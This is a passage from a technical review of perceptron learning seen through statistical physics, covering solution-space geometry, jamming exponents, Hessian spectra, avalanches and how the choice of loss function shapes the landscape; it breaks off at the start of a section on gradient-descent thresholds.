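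Solutions with enough margin to spare, by contrast, form a large convex core. Suppose two solutions satisfy every example with a stricter margin k and have overlap q. The lowest possible product at their midpoint is k/√((1+q)/2), so the whole arc between them consists of solutions if k is at least κ√((1+q)/2), which is about −0.40 in the example. For every weighted average of any number of such solutions to be a solution too, k must be at least κ√q, or about −0.30. The core consists of solutions with k above this value.

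An even stricter margin lets a solution connect to the typical ones outside the core. Let w₁ satisfy the required margin κ, let w₂ satisfy the margin κp, and let p be their overlap, which we take to be positive. Any point on the arc between them has the form a·w₁ + b·w₂, with a and b not negative. Its product with any example, in units of √N, is at least

aκ + bκp = κ(a + bp)

The quantity a + bp is the overlap between that point and w₁, so it is at most 1. Since κ is negative, the product is at least κ, and every point on the arc is a solution.

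At a load of 1, Annesi and colleagues put this threshold at −0.171, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.34. Many solutions have at least this margin, because margins up to about 0.47 are attainable at this load. Each of them connects by a direct arc to almost every other solution. A set is called star-shaped if some of its points connect directly to all the others, and those points form its kernel. Any two typical solutions are therefore connected by a path through the kernel, even though the direct arc between them is blocked.

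The geometric argument holds for any two weight vectors and does not depend on replicas. It gives a rigorous result below a load of 2, where, by Cover's count, some w₂ satisfies every example at zero margin. Any solution within 90° of w₂ must then connect to it by an arc of solutions. The replica calculation is needed for the claim that nearly all solutions connect to the kernel at every load up to the one where replica symmetry breaks.

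Annesi and colleagues tested the picture at a margin of −0.5 with several training methods. For each method, they measured the largest fraction of examples violated at any point on the arc between the solution it found and a solution with nearly the highest possible margin.

- Simulated annealing, which adds random motion and slowly reduces it, gave solutions close to typical ones. Their arcs stayed free of violations until very near the load at which replica symmetry breaks.
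- Stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding extra slack even on satisfied examples, gave solutions with more slack than typical ones. Their arcs stayed free of violations up to a higher load.
- The classic perceptron algorithm, which corrects violated examples one at a time, gave solutions with many examples right at the margin when it took small steps. Their arcs broke at a lower load.

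The perceptron algorithm's result shows a limit of the star-shaped picture, because the replica calculation covers almost all solutions by volume and the algorithm ends up among the rare exceptions. Annesi (2025), in *Statistical Physics Methods for Non-Convex Neural Network Models*, reports that with larger steps, the algorithm reaches solutions that do connect directly to each other.

Cross-entropy training also pulls weights toward the core. When Annesi and colleagues started it from two typical solutions with a barrier between them, the barrier disappeared within a few passes through the data. Pairs of runs from independent random starts had no barrier between them as soon as both reached zero violations. This held up to a load near the one at which their arcs to the high-margin solution also broke. Training with cross-entropy therefore avoids much of the non-convexity, at least at low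 loads.

### Holes and corners

A star-shaped set cannot have holes, because one can shrink it along its arcs to a point in the kernel. Kent-Dobias nevertheless finds holes in the solution set at low loads by counting its corners and the balls that fit snugly inside it.

A corner is a point where D obstacle boundaries meet, where D = N − 1 is the dimension of the sphere. An inscribed ball touches D + 1 boundaries, so it cannot grow or move without hitting one. If a tiny ball in a corner grows while touching the same D boundaries, its centre traces a path. The paths from all the corners form a network whose endpoints are the corners and whose junctions are the centres of inscribed balls, with D + 1 paths meeting at each junction.

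If the solution set has no holes, this network has no loops, and n junctions come with n(D − 1) + 2 corners. In two dimensions, a region with 13 inscribed circles then has 15 corners. Closing a loop around a hole joins two loose ends, which removes two corners and leaves 13 for the same 13 circles. A large surplus of balls over corners therefore means that the set contains many loops.

For the perceptron, the surplus follows from how the number of corners depends on the margin. A corner needs about N examples exactly at the margin and all the others above it. Where typical corners are unrelated to each other, as they are near the maximum, their number varies with the margin like φ(κ)^N × Φ(−κ)^(M−N). Starting from a very negative margin, this number first rises as the margin increases and then falls. The maximum lies where

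α = 1 − κ Φ(−κ)/φ(κ)

Each inscribed ball corresponds to a corner at some stricter margin, so the number of balls includes the corners at every margin above the required one. If the number of corners peaks at a margin above the required one, the balls exponentially outnumber the corners at the required margin. This holds for loads up to 1.98 at a margin of −0.5, and up to 11.8 at −1.5. In that regime, Kent-Dobias expects a connected solution set with many holes.

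The example with load 1 is at the lower limit of his analysis, since corners need at least about one example per weight. At a load of 1.5, both results apply, and they can both be correct despite seeming to conflict, because they describe different solutions. Annesi and colleagues' star contains almost all of the volume, whereas corners have N examples exactly at the margin, which a random solution never has. The holes must involve parts of the set too small to affect a random sample.

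At higher loads, balls and corners are equal in number to leading order, which suggests that the solution set consists of one or more pieces without holes. The count cannot distinguish one piece from many, so it does not show when the solution set splits into separate pieces. Kent-Dobias's argument combines a replica calculation with reasoning about the network, but is not a proof. His earlier method, based on a topological quantity called the Euler characteristic, handles only problems whose constraints are equations, so it does not cover the perceptron's inequalities.

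### Counting the stopping places

Where the loss is positive, gradient descent stops at isolated points where the gradient vanishes. Theorists try to count these points, usually with the Kac–Rice formula, which integrates over the landscape. The integrand contains the absolute value of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the absolute value is hard to handle.

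Dropping it makes the count useless. On a circle, each minimum then counts as +1 and each maximum as −1, so the total is zero however rugged the landscape is. For example, the landscape of the three patterns on a circle has three low places (two local minima and the arc of solutions) and three peaks, which gives 3 − 3 = 0.

In *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking*, Kent-Dobias (2026) keeps the absolute value by extending an algebraic technique from field theory. The extended theory could need 256 quantities to describe the answer. He assumes that its symmetries break only in the one way that the absolute value requires, which leaves five. One of his worked examples is the perceptron, for which he calculates the logarithm of the average number of stopping points. Rare sets of examples can inflate that average, much as they inflate the average volume of solutions.

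## What happens exactly at the jamming point?

At jamming, the examples that press on a zero-loss weight vector hold it in place. When the margin is positive, there are fewer such examples than weights, and nothing unusual happens near the jamming point. When the margin is negative, the number of such examples exactly equals the number of weights. The gaps to examples that almost touch the vector, and the forces from examples that press on it weakly, then follow the same statistical laws as in a jammed packing of spheres.

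### Contacts and forces

An example is a contact if w violates it or if its slack is exactly zero. The contact number c is the number of contacts divided by the number of weights. Franz and colleagues define the contact force f as the size of the violation, −h, which is how strongly the example pushes on w. When w is at a minimum, the pushes add up to a vector that points along w or directly against it, which cannot move w because its length is fixed.

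All the violations vanish together as the loss goes to zero, but the ratio of each force to the average force stays finite, so forces can still be defined at jamming. Forces also exist on the satisfiable side. If w moves at random through the solution region, it hits the region's boundaries, and an example that confines it more tightly exerts a larger force on average. Altieri (2017), in *Higher order corrections to the effective potential close to the jamming transition*, finds that near jamming the effective energy of an example depends on the logarithm of its average slack, so the force is inversely proportional to the average slack.

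In the earlier example with two weights and patterns at 0°, 180° and 270°, gradient descent jams with w at 45° when the required cosine reaches −0.71. The contacts are the patterns at 180° and 270°, so there are as many contacts as weights. Equal forces toward 180° and 270° add up to a force toward 225°, directly opposite w. Unequal forces would leave a sideways force, so the positions of the contacts fix the ratio of the forces. If we remove either contact, w slides away along the circle.

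### One contact per weight

Two counting arguments show why c = 1 is special. The first shows that c ≤ 1. At jamming, each contact gives one equation, because its slack must be zero. There are N unknowns, which are the N − 1 coordinates of w on the sphere and the margin at which jamming occurs. For random patterns, the equations cannot outnumber the unknowns, so there can be at most N contacts.

The second argument uses the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss in each direction. At jamming, the Hessian is a sum of one term per contact, and each term adds curvature only along that contact's pattern. So with Nc contacts, N(1 − c) directions remain flat.

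If w turns by 10° toward one of these flat directions, which is at right angles to every contact pattern, its product with each contact pattern is multiplied by cos 10° ≈ 0.985.

- At a margin of 0.5, the products fall from 0.5 to 0.492. The turn violates every contact by about 0.008, so w cannot move this way even though the loss has no curvature there. The loss rises only as the fourth power of the angle.
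- At a margin of −0.5, the products rise from −0.5 to −0.492. Every contact opens, and w has room to move in all directions, so it was not jammed in the first place.

A jammed state with a negative margin therefore cannot have flat directions and must have N contacts. Folena and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the Hessian, finding that minima with c below 1 exist only at positive margins. Physicists call a state isostatic if c = 1, hypostatic if c < 1, and hyperstatic if c > 1.

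For non-negative margins, Franz and Parisi give the full distribution of slacks at capacity. It is the distribution for a random w, with all the negative slacks moved to exactly zero. The contacts therefore make up a fraction Φ(κ) of the examples, so c = α_c Φ(κ).

| Margin κ | Capacity | Contacts per weight | Share of examples in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.665 | 69% |
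| 0 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 4.70 | 1 | 21% |
| −1.5 | 36.6 | 1 | 2.7% |

A perceptron with 1,000 weights and a margin of 0.5 jams with 665 contacts and 335 flat directions. At a margin of −0.5, the replica-symmetric calculation gives 1.47 contacts per weight, which exceeds the maximum of 1. Full replica symmetry breaking gives exactly 1 along the whole capacity line at negative margins. The capacities at negative margins are the one-step replica-symmetry-breaking values.

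The same counting works for spheres and goes back to Maxwell. Each sphere in three dimensions has three coordinates, and each contact involves two spheres, so an isostatic packing has six contacts per sphere on average. *A review on shear jamming* (2023) notes that removing a single contact from such a packing can free a motion that extends through the entire system. Real packings contain rattlers, which are loose spheres that must be left out of the count. The perceptron has no rattlers, because every weight takes part in every constraint.

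At c = 1 the contacts also determine all the forces up to an overall scale, because force balance gives as many equations as there are unknown forces. This helps in simulations near jamming, where the forces become too small to measure accurately but can still be computed from the patterns of the contacts.

### Small slacks and weak forces

At a positive margin, the slacks of the examples just beyond the contacts are spread roughly evenly. With a margin of 0.5 and 1,000 weights, the formula for the slacks gives between three and four examples with slacks from 0 to 0.01, and about half as many from 0 to 0.005.

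At a negative margin, nearly touching examples are much more common. The densities of small slacks h and of weak forces f follow power laws:

density of slacks ∝ h^(−γ), with γ = 0.41269

density of forces ∝ f^θ, with θ = 0.42311

The density of slacks h grows without limit as h goes to zero. Halving the range of slacks we look at removes only a third of the examples in it. Weak forces are rare by comparison, and halving the range of forces removes 63% of the contacts.

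The exponents γ and θ both come from the replica equations near jamming. If ε is the distance to capacity and q is the overlap within the smallest groups of solutions, 1 − q shrinks as ε^k with k = 1.41574. Franz and colleagues show that k determines both exponents, with γ = (2 − k)/k and θ = (3k − 4)/(2 − k).

Physicists already knew these exponents from the exact replica solution for hard spheres at jamming in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Franz and Parisi trace the agreement to very small slacks and forces, where the perceptron's equations and boundary conditions are the same as those of the spheres. The distributions of large slacks and strong forces differ. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) also describes the two scaling theories as exactly the same.

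### Why weak forces require small slacks

The exponents satisfy γ = 1/(2 + θ). In 2012, Wyart found a mechanical argument for this relation in spheres, and Franz and Parisi adapted it to the perceptron.

At a negative margin, the search for the largest margin again amounts to a search for the longest w in a flat-sided region, and a jammed w sits at a corner where N of the sides meet. Let F be the weakest of the N forces. Now move w away from that one contact by a small amount s while it keeps touching the other N − 1. Only one motion does this, and it changes the squared length of w by

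−F s + A N s²

where A is a constant of order 1. The vector first gets shorter, which is why the corner is a local optimum. Beyond s = F/(AN), however, it is longer than it was at the corner. The jammed state is stable against this motion only if w runs into another example before it gets that far. Weak forces make the required distance short, so there must be examples with very small slacks to block the way.

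The power laws turn this into a condition on the exponents. Among about N contacts, the weakest force is of order N^(−1/(1+θ)), and the smallest slack is of order N^(−1/(1−γ)). A new contact forms in time if the smallest slack is no larger than the weakest force divided by N, which requires

γ ≥ 1/(2 + θ)

The calculated exponents make the two sides equal. With 1,000 weights, and ignoring constant factors, the weakest force is about 1/128. The motion becomes favourable at a distance of about 1/128,000, which is also about the size of the smallest slack. The state is therefore only just stable, which is called marginal stability. When physicists first solved the equations for the exponents, they could confirm the equality only numerically. Franz and colleagues later derived it by matching the solutions on either side of the jamming point.

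The argument doesn't apply at a positive margin, where the largest margin corresponds to the shortest w. Opening a contact then lengthens w from the start, so stability doesn't require small slacks.

### Tests in simulations

Franz and Parisi looked for the power laws in perceptrons with 50 to 400 weights. They minimised the quadratic hinge loss from a random start at a margin too high to satisfy, then lowered the margin until the loss was about 10⁻¹². The resulting jammed state had a margin of about −0.431. Their text gives the load as 3, but the caption of their force data gives 4. Only 4 fits this margin, since the replica-symmetric capacity formula gives a load of 3 at a margin of about −0.25 and a load of 4 at −0.405.

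Franz and Parisi's best data were for the forces, and these agreed with the predicted θ. They fitted only the height of the curve and kept the exponent at its predicted value, so the fit checks consistency but doesn't measure the exponent independently. Franz and colleagues later extended the comparison to 1,600 weights. *Scaling collapse at the jamming transition* (2015) used a different algorithm, which solves a sequence of linear programs, and measured how the smallest slack and the weakest force change with the number of weights. It supports the link with spheres and gives more precise estimates of the exponents than earlier work.

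The replica calculation describes solutions at capacity. These algorithms jam before reaching capacity, in states that depend on the search method, but their exponents still agree with those it predicts. Folena and colleagues report the same agreement for gradient descent in sphere packings, and list the reason for such strong universality as an open problem.

In two and three dimensions, the evidence that sphere packings share the perceptron's exponents comes from simulations, not an exact solution. Some weak forces in these packings come from small local motions that have no counterpart in the perceptron, and the exponents agree only after researchers separate out these forces. One group also reported a different exponent in packings made by random organization, a procedure that randomly displaces overlapping particles. *Glass and jamming transitions in a random organization model* (2026)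 attributes the discrepancy to data taken too far from jamming. It counts particles as touching only when the gap between them is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### An isostatic problem without power laws

One might suspect that having one contact per weight is enough to produce the power laws. Franz and Parisi tested this with a variant of the perceptron called random linear programming. They let w have any length and added a random number s to each example's product, so that the constraint becomes

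(ξ·w)/√N + s ≥ κ

The task is to find the largest κ for which some w satisfies every constraint. Below a load of 2, κ has no maximum because, by Cover's count, some w has a positive product with every pattern, and making that w longer raises κ without limit. Above a load of 2, the maximum is finite. The problem is a linear program, so it is convex at every load, and its solution lies at a corner. Since there are N + 1 unknowns (the weights and κ), N + 1 constraints meet there. The number of contacts per weight is therefore 1 for large N.

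The replica-symmetric solution of this variant is marginally stable, as in the jammed perceptron, but its slack distribution stays finite at zero. Simulations showed no power law in either the slacks or the forces. Stability does not require one here because the objective is κ rather than the length of w, so moving away from a weak contact never leads to a better state.

Isostaticity alone therefore does not cause the power laws. Franz and Parisi conclude that the splitting of solutions into groups is also crucial, although they say they cannot explain the connection. Non-convexity alone does not guarantee c = 1 either. Folena and colleagues mention a modified perceptron that is non-convex but jams with fewer contacts, as packings of ellipsoids do. This perceptron belongs to a different universality class.

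### The curvature of a minimum

Above capacity, the loss at a minimum is positive, and the Hessian describes how quickly the loss rises as w moves away from that minimum. Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2015) calculated the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures of the loss along N perpendicular directions, in *Universal Spectrum of Normal Modes in Low-Temperature Glasses*.

For the perceptron, the Hessian is

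(1/N) Σ ξξᵀ − ζ I, summed over violated examples

where I is the identity matrix and ζ is the sum of h² + κh over the violated examples, divided by N. The first part is the curvature that the contacts supply. The second comes from the curvature of the sphere, the effect that opened or closed all the contacts in the 10° turn. Near jamming, ζ is positive for a negative margin, which makes every direction softer, and negative for a positive margin, which makes every direction stiffer.

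The position of w depends on the patterns, but each slack adds up so many small terms that one can treat the contact patterns as independent random vectors when N is large. Marchenko and Pastur worked out the eigenvalues of such matrices in 1967. Applied here, their law gives the density of curvatures λ as

ρ(λ) = √((λ − λ₋)(λ₊ − λ)) / (2π(λ + ζ)), for λ between λ₋ and λ₊

with λ± = (√c ± 1)² − ζ. If c is below 1, there is also a spike at −ζ that contains the N(1 − c) directions without contacts. The lower end of the spectrum takes a different form in each part of the phase diagram:

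| State | Contact number | Softest directions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive margin, at capacity | below 1 | N(1 − c) flat directions, then a gap |
| Positive margin, just above capacity | below 1 | the same directions, with equal positive curvature |
| Positive margin, high load | above 1 | no spike, and all curvatures well above zero |
| Negative margin, at jamming | 1 | density grows as 1/√λ toward zero |
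| Negative margin, above capacity | above 1 | density falls as √λ and reaches zero only at λ = 0 |

A minimum cannot have negative curvatures, so (√c − 1)² must be at least ζ. When the margin is negative, minima above capacity have just enough contacts to satisfy this condition, so their smallest curvature is zero. Near jamming, ζ is proportional to the average violation, so the number of contacts beyond one per weight grows as the square root of the average violation. The number of extra contacts in compressed soft spheres grows in the same way.

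In their 2015 simulations, Franz and colleagues minimised the loss of perceptrons with 1,600 weights at a load of 4. At margins of 0.5 and 0, the spectrum matched the replica-symmetric prediction. At −0.3, a Marchenko–Pastur curve with no gap fitted the data, with ζ = 0.037 and c = 1.42, compared with a replica-symmetric value of c = αΦ(κ) = 1.53. Their algorithm stopped in local minima rather than the lowest one, so the absence of a gap is a property of the minima that a search reaches.

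Soft directions come from both the nested grouping of solutions and the system being close to isostatic. The nested grouping removes the gap everywhere in the glassy part of the unsatisfiable phase, but leaves few directions with curvature close to zero. In the simulated minimum at −0.3, only about 0.5% of the directions have a curvature below 0.01, according to the fitted curve. Being close to isostatic adds many more. At jamming, the share below 0.01 is 6.4%, although the average curvature is 1. Slightly above jamming, both effects appear in one spectrum, which follows √λ for curvatures well below ζ and 1/√λ for curvatures well above it.

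A given push moves w a distance inversely proportional to the curvature, so it moves w 100 times as far along a direction with curvature 0.01 as along one with curvature 1. A small change to the data can therefore shift a marginal minimum a long way. The soft directions are spread over all the weights, so this shift changes nearly every weight a little. Near jamming, a single slow direction outside this spectrum, rather than the soft directions, controls the training time.

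In sphere packings, each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the square of a vibration frequency. *Vibrational density of states of jammed packing* (2020) recounts how Parisi showed that the Hessian of soft spheres also follows the Marchenko–Pastur law as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. The perceptron's spectrum reproduces the excess of low-frequency vibrations that physicists see in glasses, but the perceptron has no sound waves. In three dimensions, the number of sound waves grows with frequency in the same way as the number of soft vibrations of a marginal minimum, so the two are hard to tell apart.

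### Avalanches

A marginally stable minimum does not always shift smoothly when the problem changes a little. It may disappear or stop being the lowest, and the system jumps to another one. Physicists call these jumps avalanches. Franz and Spigler (2016), in *Mean-field avalanches in jammed spheres*, calculated how often jumps of each size occur in systems with full replica symmetry breaking. They find that the density of jumps of size S falls as S^(−τ), with

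τ = (3 + θ)/(2 + θ) ≈ 1.41

at jamming, and τ = 1 in the phase above it. Since γ = 1/(2 + θ), the exponent at jamming is simply 1 + γ. Jumps ten times as large are about 26 times rarer at jamming and 10 times rarer above it.

Franz and Spigler compared this with simulations of 500 to 4,000 soft spheres in three dimensions. They sheared each packing in 1,000 tiny steps, let it settle after every step, and recorded the drops in energy. The fitted exponent was 1.52 ± 0.075 at jamming and about 1.11 ± 0.03 in two denser packings. Both values are close to the theory and clearly different from each other. However, the values for the denser packings exceed 1 by almost four times the quoted error, and Franz and Spigler caution that their data are not good enough to determine the exponents properly.

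The jumps also make the stiffness of a packing hard to define. As Franz and Spigler made the steps smaller, the average stiffness over many packings settled to a fixed value, but the variance grew in inverse proportion to the step size. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how a single packing will respond to a very small push.

*Surfing on minima of isostatic landscapes* (2020) finds avalanches in the perceptron itself. It uses a linear loss, for which the critical behaviour extends beyond the jamming point. Both the loss and the position of w change in jumps whose sizes follow power laws. The exponents measured as the system moves between minima agree with those calculated for the lowest minima, even though the system need not reach the lowest minima as it moves.

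## Does the choice of loss function change the landscape?

All losses that are zero for satisfied examples and positive for violated ones share the same solutions, so switching between them does not affect the capacity. It can change the landscape wherever some example is violated. Gradient descent starts in this region and, above capacity, must also end there.

In the example of three patterns on a circle, gradient descent on the quadratic hinge loss could get stuck at 45° or 135°. If each violated example instead adds the size of its violation to the loss, rather than half its square, the local minima move. Between 30° and 60°, where two obstacles overlap, the loss becomes (cos θ − 0.5) + (sin θ − 0.5). This has a peak of 0.414 at 45°, where the old minimum was, and new minima of 0.366 at 30° and 60°. At 30°, one example is violated and another has a slack of exactly zero. The solutions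 still fill the arc from 240° to 300°.

### Why the linear cost is the border

Franz, Sclocchi and Urbani (2019), in *Critical jammed phase of the linear perceptron*, consider losses that assign |h|^p/p to each violated example. Setting p = 2 gives the quadratic hinge, and p = 1 gives the linear hinge, the usual loss for support vector machines, which are large-margin classifiers.

A violated example pushes on w with force |h|^(p−1). For p = 2 the force shrinks with the violation. For p = 1 it equals 1 however small the violation. For p below 1 it grows without limit as the violation goes to zero.

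The exponent also determines whether it is cheaper to share a violation among several examples or to load it onto one:

| Exponent p | One example violated by 0.2 | Two examples violated by 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ½ | 0.89 | 1.26 |

When the exponent p is above 1, the loss per example is convex, so spreading a given total violation over many examples gives a lower total loss than concentrating it on a few. The reverse holds below p = 1, where the loss is concave, and at p = 1 the two give the same total loss. *Statistical physics of complex systems* notes that no general theory exists yet for exponents below 1.

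The linear loss can produce a glassy landscape even though its cost per example is convex, because constraining w to the sphere can make the problem non-convex.

### How the kink collects examples

The linear loss has a kink at zero slack, where the force jumps from 1 to 0. An example exactly at the kink can exert any force between 0 and 1, much as a shelf pushes up with whatever force its load requires, up to the shelf's strength.

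Suppose we train without one particular example and its slack comes out as h₀. Then we add the example to the loss, which pushes its slack upward. Let χ be the distance that a force of 1 moves the slack. The replica-symmetric equations for the linear loss allow three outcomes:

- If h₀ is positive, the example is already satisfied and nothing changes.
- If h₀ lies between −χ and 0, a force of |h₀|/χ raises the slack to exactly zero and holds it there.
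- If h₀ is below −χ, even the full force of 1 is too weak. The slack rises by χ and the example stays violated.

Under the quadratic hinge, the force weakens as the slack approaches zero, so a violated example moves closer to the margin but never reaches it. Its slack ends at h₀/(1 + χ), where χ has a different value here.

For 1,000 weights, 5,000 random examples and a margin of 0.757, where both losses have a single minimum, the equations give these numbers:

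| At the minimum | Linear hinge | Quadratic hinge |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with room to spare | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Exactly at the margin | 980 | 0 |
| Violated | 2,900 | 3,880 |
| Mislabelled (included in violated) | 1,450 | 1,640 |

The equations also predict a linear loss of 2.54 per weight at this point, and the simulations of Franz and colleagues gave 2.540 ± 0.013.

### One minimum or many

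Away from its kinks, the linear loss has no curvature, so the curvature of the sphere determines whether a stationary point is stable. At a stationary point, the forces from all the examples add up to a net force along w, directed either outward or inward.

When the loss pulls w outward at a minimum, any sideways turn of w raises the loss, and the minimum is the lowest point on the sphere. The loss is convex inside the ball enclosed by the sphere, so if it can be lowered only by leaving the ball, no point in the ball is lower.

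An inward pull acts like gravity on a pendulum balanced upside down, so turning w lowers the loss in every direction that the examples at the kink don't block. The counting argument for jamming at a negative margin then applies, with N − 1 in place of N because the margin is now fixed, so every minimum of this kind has N − 1 examples with a slack of exactly zero. If only these examples count as contacts, the minimum is isostatic at any distance above capacity.

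The pull is inward when the examples that push on w have negative products with it on average, weighted by their forces. Badly mislabelled examples can outweigh the rest, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee an outward pull. Franz and colleagues locate the boundary with the stability test for replica symmetry. Solving the equations at several loads gives the margin above which the minimum is unique:

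| Load | Quadratic hinge | Linear hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.02 |

The column for the quadratic hinge follows from Franz and colleagues' earlier result that symmetry breaks at zero margin for every load above 2. Every violated example adds curvature under the quadratic hinge, but only examples at the kink do under the linear hinge, so the linear hinge is glassy over a wider range. At a margin of 0.22 and a load of 5, about 3.5 times the capacity, the linear hinge has many minima and the quadratic hinge has one.

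### The numerical test

Franz and colleagues tested this with 1,024 weights at a load of 5. They replaced the kink in the loss, which is awkward for gradient-based methods, with a short parabola of width ε. They then minimised the loss repeatedly, reducing ε each time until it reached 10⁻⁶, and counted examples that remained inside the parabolic strip as contacts.

The runs at a margin of 0.22 used 200 samples for each of three ε schedules, which had two, five and ten steps. Most runs ended with exactly 1,023 contacts, which is N − 1, and the rest were within a few contacts of that number. In the region with a single minimum, there were fewer contacts than weights, as the theory predicts.

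The minima at 0.22 had an average loss of 1.01 per weight, so they were far from jamming. Small slacks nevertheless followed a power law with exponent about 0.41 on both the satisfied and violated sides of zero. Contact forces became rare near 0 and near 1, with exponent about 0.42 at both ends. Both exponents are the same as at the jamming point. The power laws were absent at a margin of 0.757.

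The replica equations for the linear loss give the same exponents exactly for the lowest minimum. The local minima in the simulations share these exponents, as they do at jamming. Franz and colleagues report that the data are compatible with the predicted exponents, but they don't give error bars for the exponents themselves.

The effect also occurs in soft spheres whose energy grows linearly with their overlap. According to *Statistical physics of complex systems*, packings of such spheres are isostatic even when compressed far beyond jamming, provided the spheres differ in size. Packings of equal spheres form crystalline patches and are no longer isostatic.

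### Moving from one minimum to the next

*Surfing on minima of isostatic landscapes* follows a minimum as the problem gets harder. The simulations control the pressure, which is the total force per weight, and let the margin adjust, because raising the margin directly would break every contact at once.

As the pressure rises, the weights w at first stay fixed while the contact forces change. When one force reaches 0 or 1, that contact breaks. The weights then move in the only direction that preserves the other contacts, until a new example reaches zero slack. If some force is now outside the range from 0 to 1, another contact breaks and the process repeats. This sequence, called an avalanche, ends in a new isostatic minimum.

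As pressure rises, the margin therefore stays constant between avalanches and jumps at each one. In simulations with 64 to 1,024 weights and 100 samples per size, the pressure increment between avalanches shrank as N^(−1.20), where N is the number of weights, so ten times as many weights give about 16 times as many avalanches over the same range of pressure. The jump sizes follow the same power law as avalanches in sphere packings at jamming. Once the pressure is high enough for the pull on w to turn outward, the margin changes smoothly with pressure.

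The two hinge losses also differ just above jamming. If the margin rises by a small amount δ, the quadratic hinge turns all N contacts into violations of size about δ. Under the linear hinge, simulations at a load of 4 suggest that the number of violated examples per weight grows as δ^0.83. For δ = 0.001 and 1,000 weights, ignoring constant factors, that is about 3 violated examples, compared with 1,000 under the quadratic hinge. The linear loss rises almost in proportion to δ, while the quadratic loss rises as δ².

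### Losses with several kinks

If examples collect at one kink, a loss with two kinks might collect them at both. In *Proliferation of non-linear excitations in the piecewise-linear perceptron*, Sclocchi and Urbani (2020) tested a loss with slope 1 for small violations and slope 2 for violations larger than a constant H₀. An example at the first kink can exert a force between 0 and 1, and an example at the second can exert a force between 1 and 2.

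In simulations of 100 samples with 512 weights at a load of 4, the number of examples at each kink varied from sample to sample in the glassy region, but the two numbers always added up to N, the number of weights. The same stability argument explains this, since an example at either kink blocks one direction. Simulations with 2,048 weights showed power laws on both sides of each kink, four for the slacks and four for the forces, with the jamming exponents. The glassy region extended to a margin of about 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the linear hinge at this load.

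Sclocchi and Urbani expect each further kink in the cost function to add its own power laws. They leave open what happens with a square-root cost, whose force is infinite at zero slack.

### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is never exactly zero. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, use it in the form

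ℓ(h) = ln(1 + e^(−2γh)) / (2γ)

where γ sets how sharply it bends. The force is 1/(1 + e^(2γh)). With γ = 5, an example pushes with force 0.95 at a slack of −0.3, 0.5 at zero and 0.05 at +0.3. As γ grows, the curve approaches the linear hinge.

Satisfied examples still push w, so training does not stop at the edge of the solution region. On the circle, w moves past the edge at 240° and reaches 270°, the middle of the arc, where the smallest slack is largest.

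The minimum of cross-entropy need not be a solution, however. With γ = 5, lowering one example's slack from 0 to −0.05 raises the loss by 0.028, while raising ten others from 0.10 to 0.12 lowers it by 0.050 in total. Minimizing the loss would therefore favour this change, even though it leaves one example violated.

A convex loss on each example does not make minimisation at fixed weight length a convex problem, as the linear hinge shows, although Baldassi and colleagues write that it does for cross-entropy. The loss must also pull w outward, and at their setting of load 3, margin −0.5 and γ = 5, nearly all of the force comes from examples with negative products, which pull inward. Cross-entropy may still be easy to minimise there, but convexity does not guarantee it.

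Their main result concerns how flat the landscape is around the solutions that cross-entropy reaches, measured by the volume of other solutions at each distance. A replica calculation for the minimum of cross-entropy agreed closely with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 weights. In a separate comparison at a load of 1, the solutions with the highest margin had the most other solutions close by. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) attributes these dense regions to high-margin solutions, which are exponentially rare but gather in particular places, surrounded by solutions with gradually smaller margins.

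Annesi and colleagues likewise report that cross-entropy leads to rarer solutions that tolerate more noise in the inputs and weights. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (2023) reports that cross-entropy also widens minima in networks with one hidden layer. Part of the effect may come from the algorithm, though, since *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the noise in stochastic gradient descent as a separate bias toward flat regions.

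### Choosing a loss

If a perceptron can fit all its examples, the choice of loss mainly affects how much slack the solution has. Cross-entropy provides extra slack automatically, and a hinge loss can too if training uses a stricter margin than the task requires and still reaches zero loss.

When the perceptron can't fit every example, the quadratic hinge gives more reproducible results, because it has a single minimum at any positive margin and every run should end there. The linear hinge leaves fewer examples violated, and in the 5,000-example case above it mislabelled 1,450 instead of 1,640. But below the margins in the table of unique minima, its runs end in different places, and small changes to the problem set off avalanches.

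This drawback depends on the fixed length of w. Where the pull is inward, shrinking w would lower the loss. Standard support vector machines penalise the length of w instead of fixing it, which makes training convex with either hinge loss.

There is less evidence about performance on new examples, because random labels follow no rule that a perceptron could learn. When the labels did follow a rule, Baldassi and colleagues found that flat solutions generalised much better, which favours cross-entropy or a strict margin. None of these studies compares the linear and quadratic hinge on new examples.

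## Where does gradient descent stop finding solutions, and how slow does it get?

At a negative margin, gradient descent stops reaching zero loss at a lower load than the one where solutions cease to exist. Folena and colleagues define the gradient-descent threshold as the load at which, for large N, the probability that a run reaches zero loss drops from 1 to 0. This probability is taken over random examples and random starting weights.

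The gradient-descent threshold and the capacity coincide at positive margins, where the loss has no local minima where a run could get stuck. At negative margins the threshold is lower than the capacity, and the loads between them form the hard region, where solutions exist but gradient descent does not find them. Physicists who study packings usually use "jamming" to mean the gradient-descent threshold, and the density of 0.639 that O'Hern and colleagues found for equal spheres is one such threshold.

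### Training 256 weights

Hwang and Ikeda (2020), in *Force balance controls the relaxation time of the gradient descent algorithm*, measured where training ends and how long it takes. They used the quadratic hinge loss and, in most runs, N = 256 weights. Each step moved w by 0.1 times the negative gradient and then rescaled w to length √N. Time is the number of steps times 0.1. A run ended when the root mean square of the gradient's components tangent to the sphere fell below 10⁻¹⁰.

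At a margin of 0.5, the loss decayed exponentially to zero at loads of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, but levelled off at a positive value at 1.125. At a margin of −0.5, it decayed exponentially at loads of 3, 4 and 4.25 and levelled off at 5. Runs at many loads in between located the transitions:

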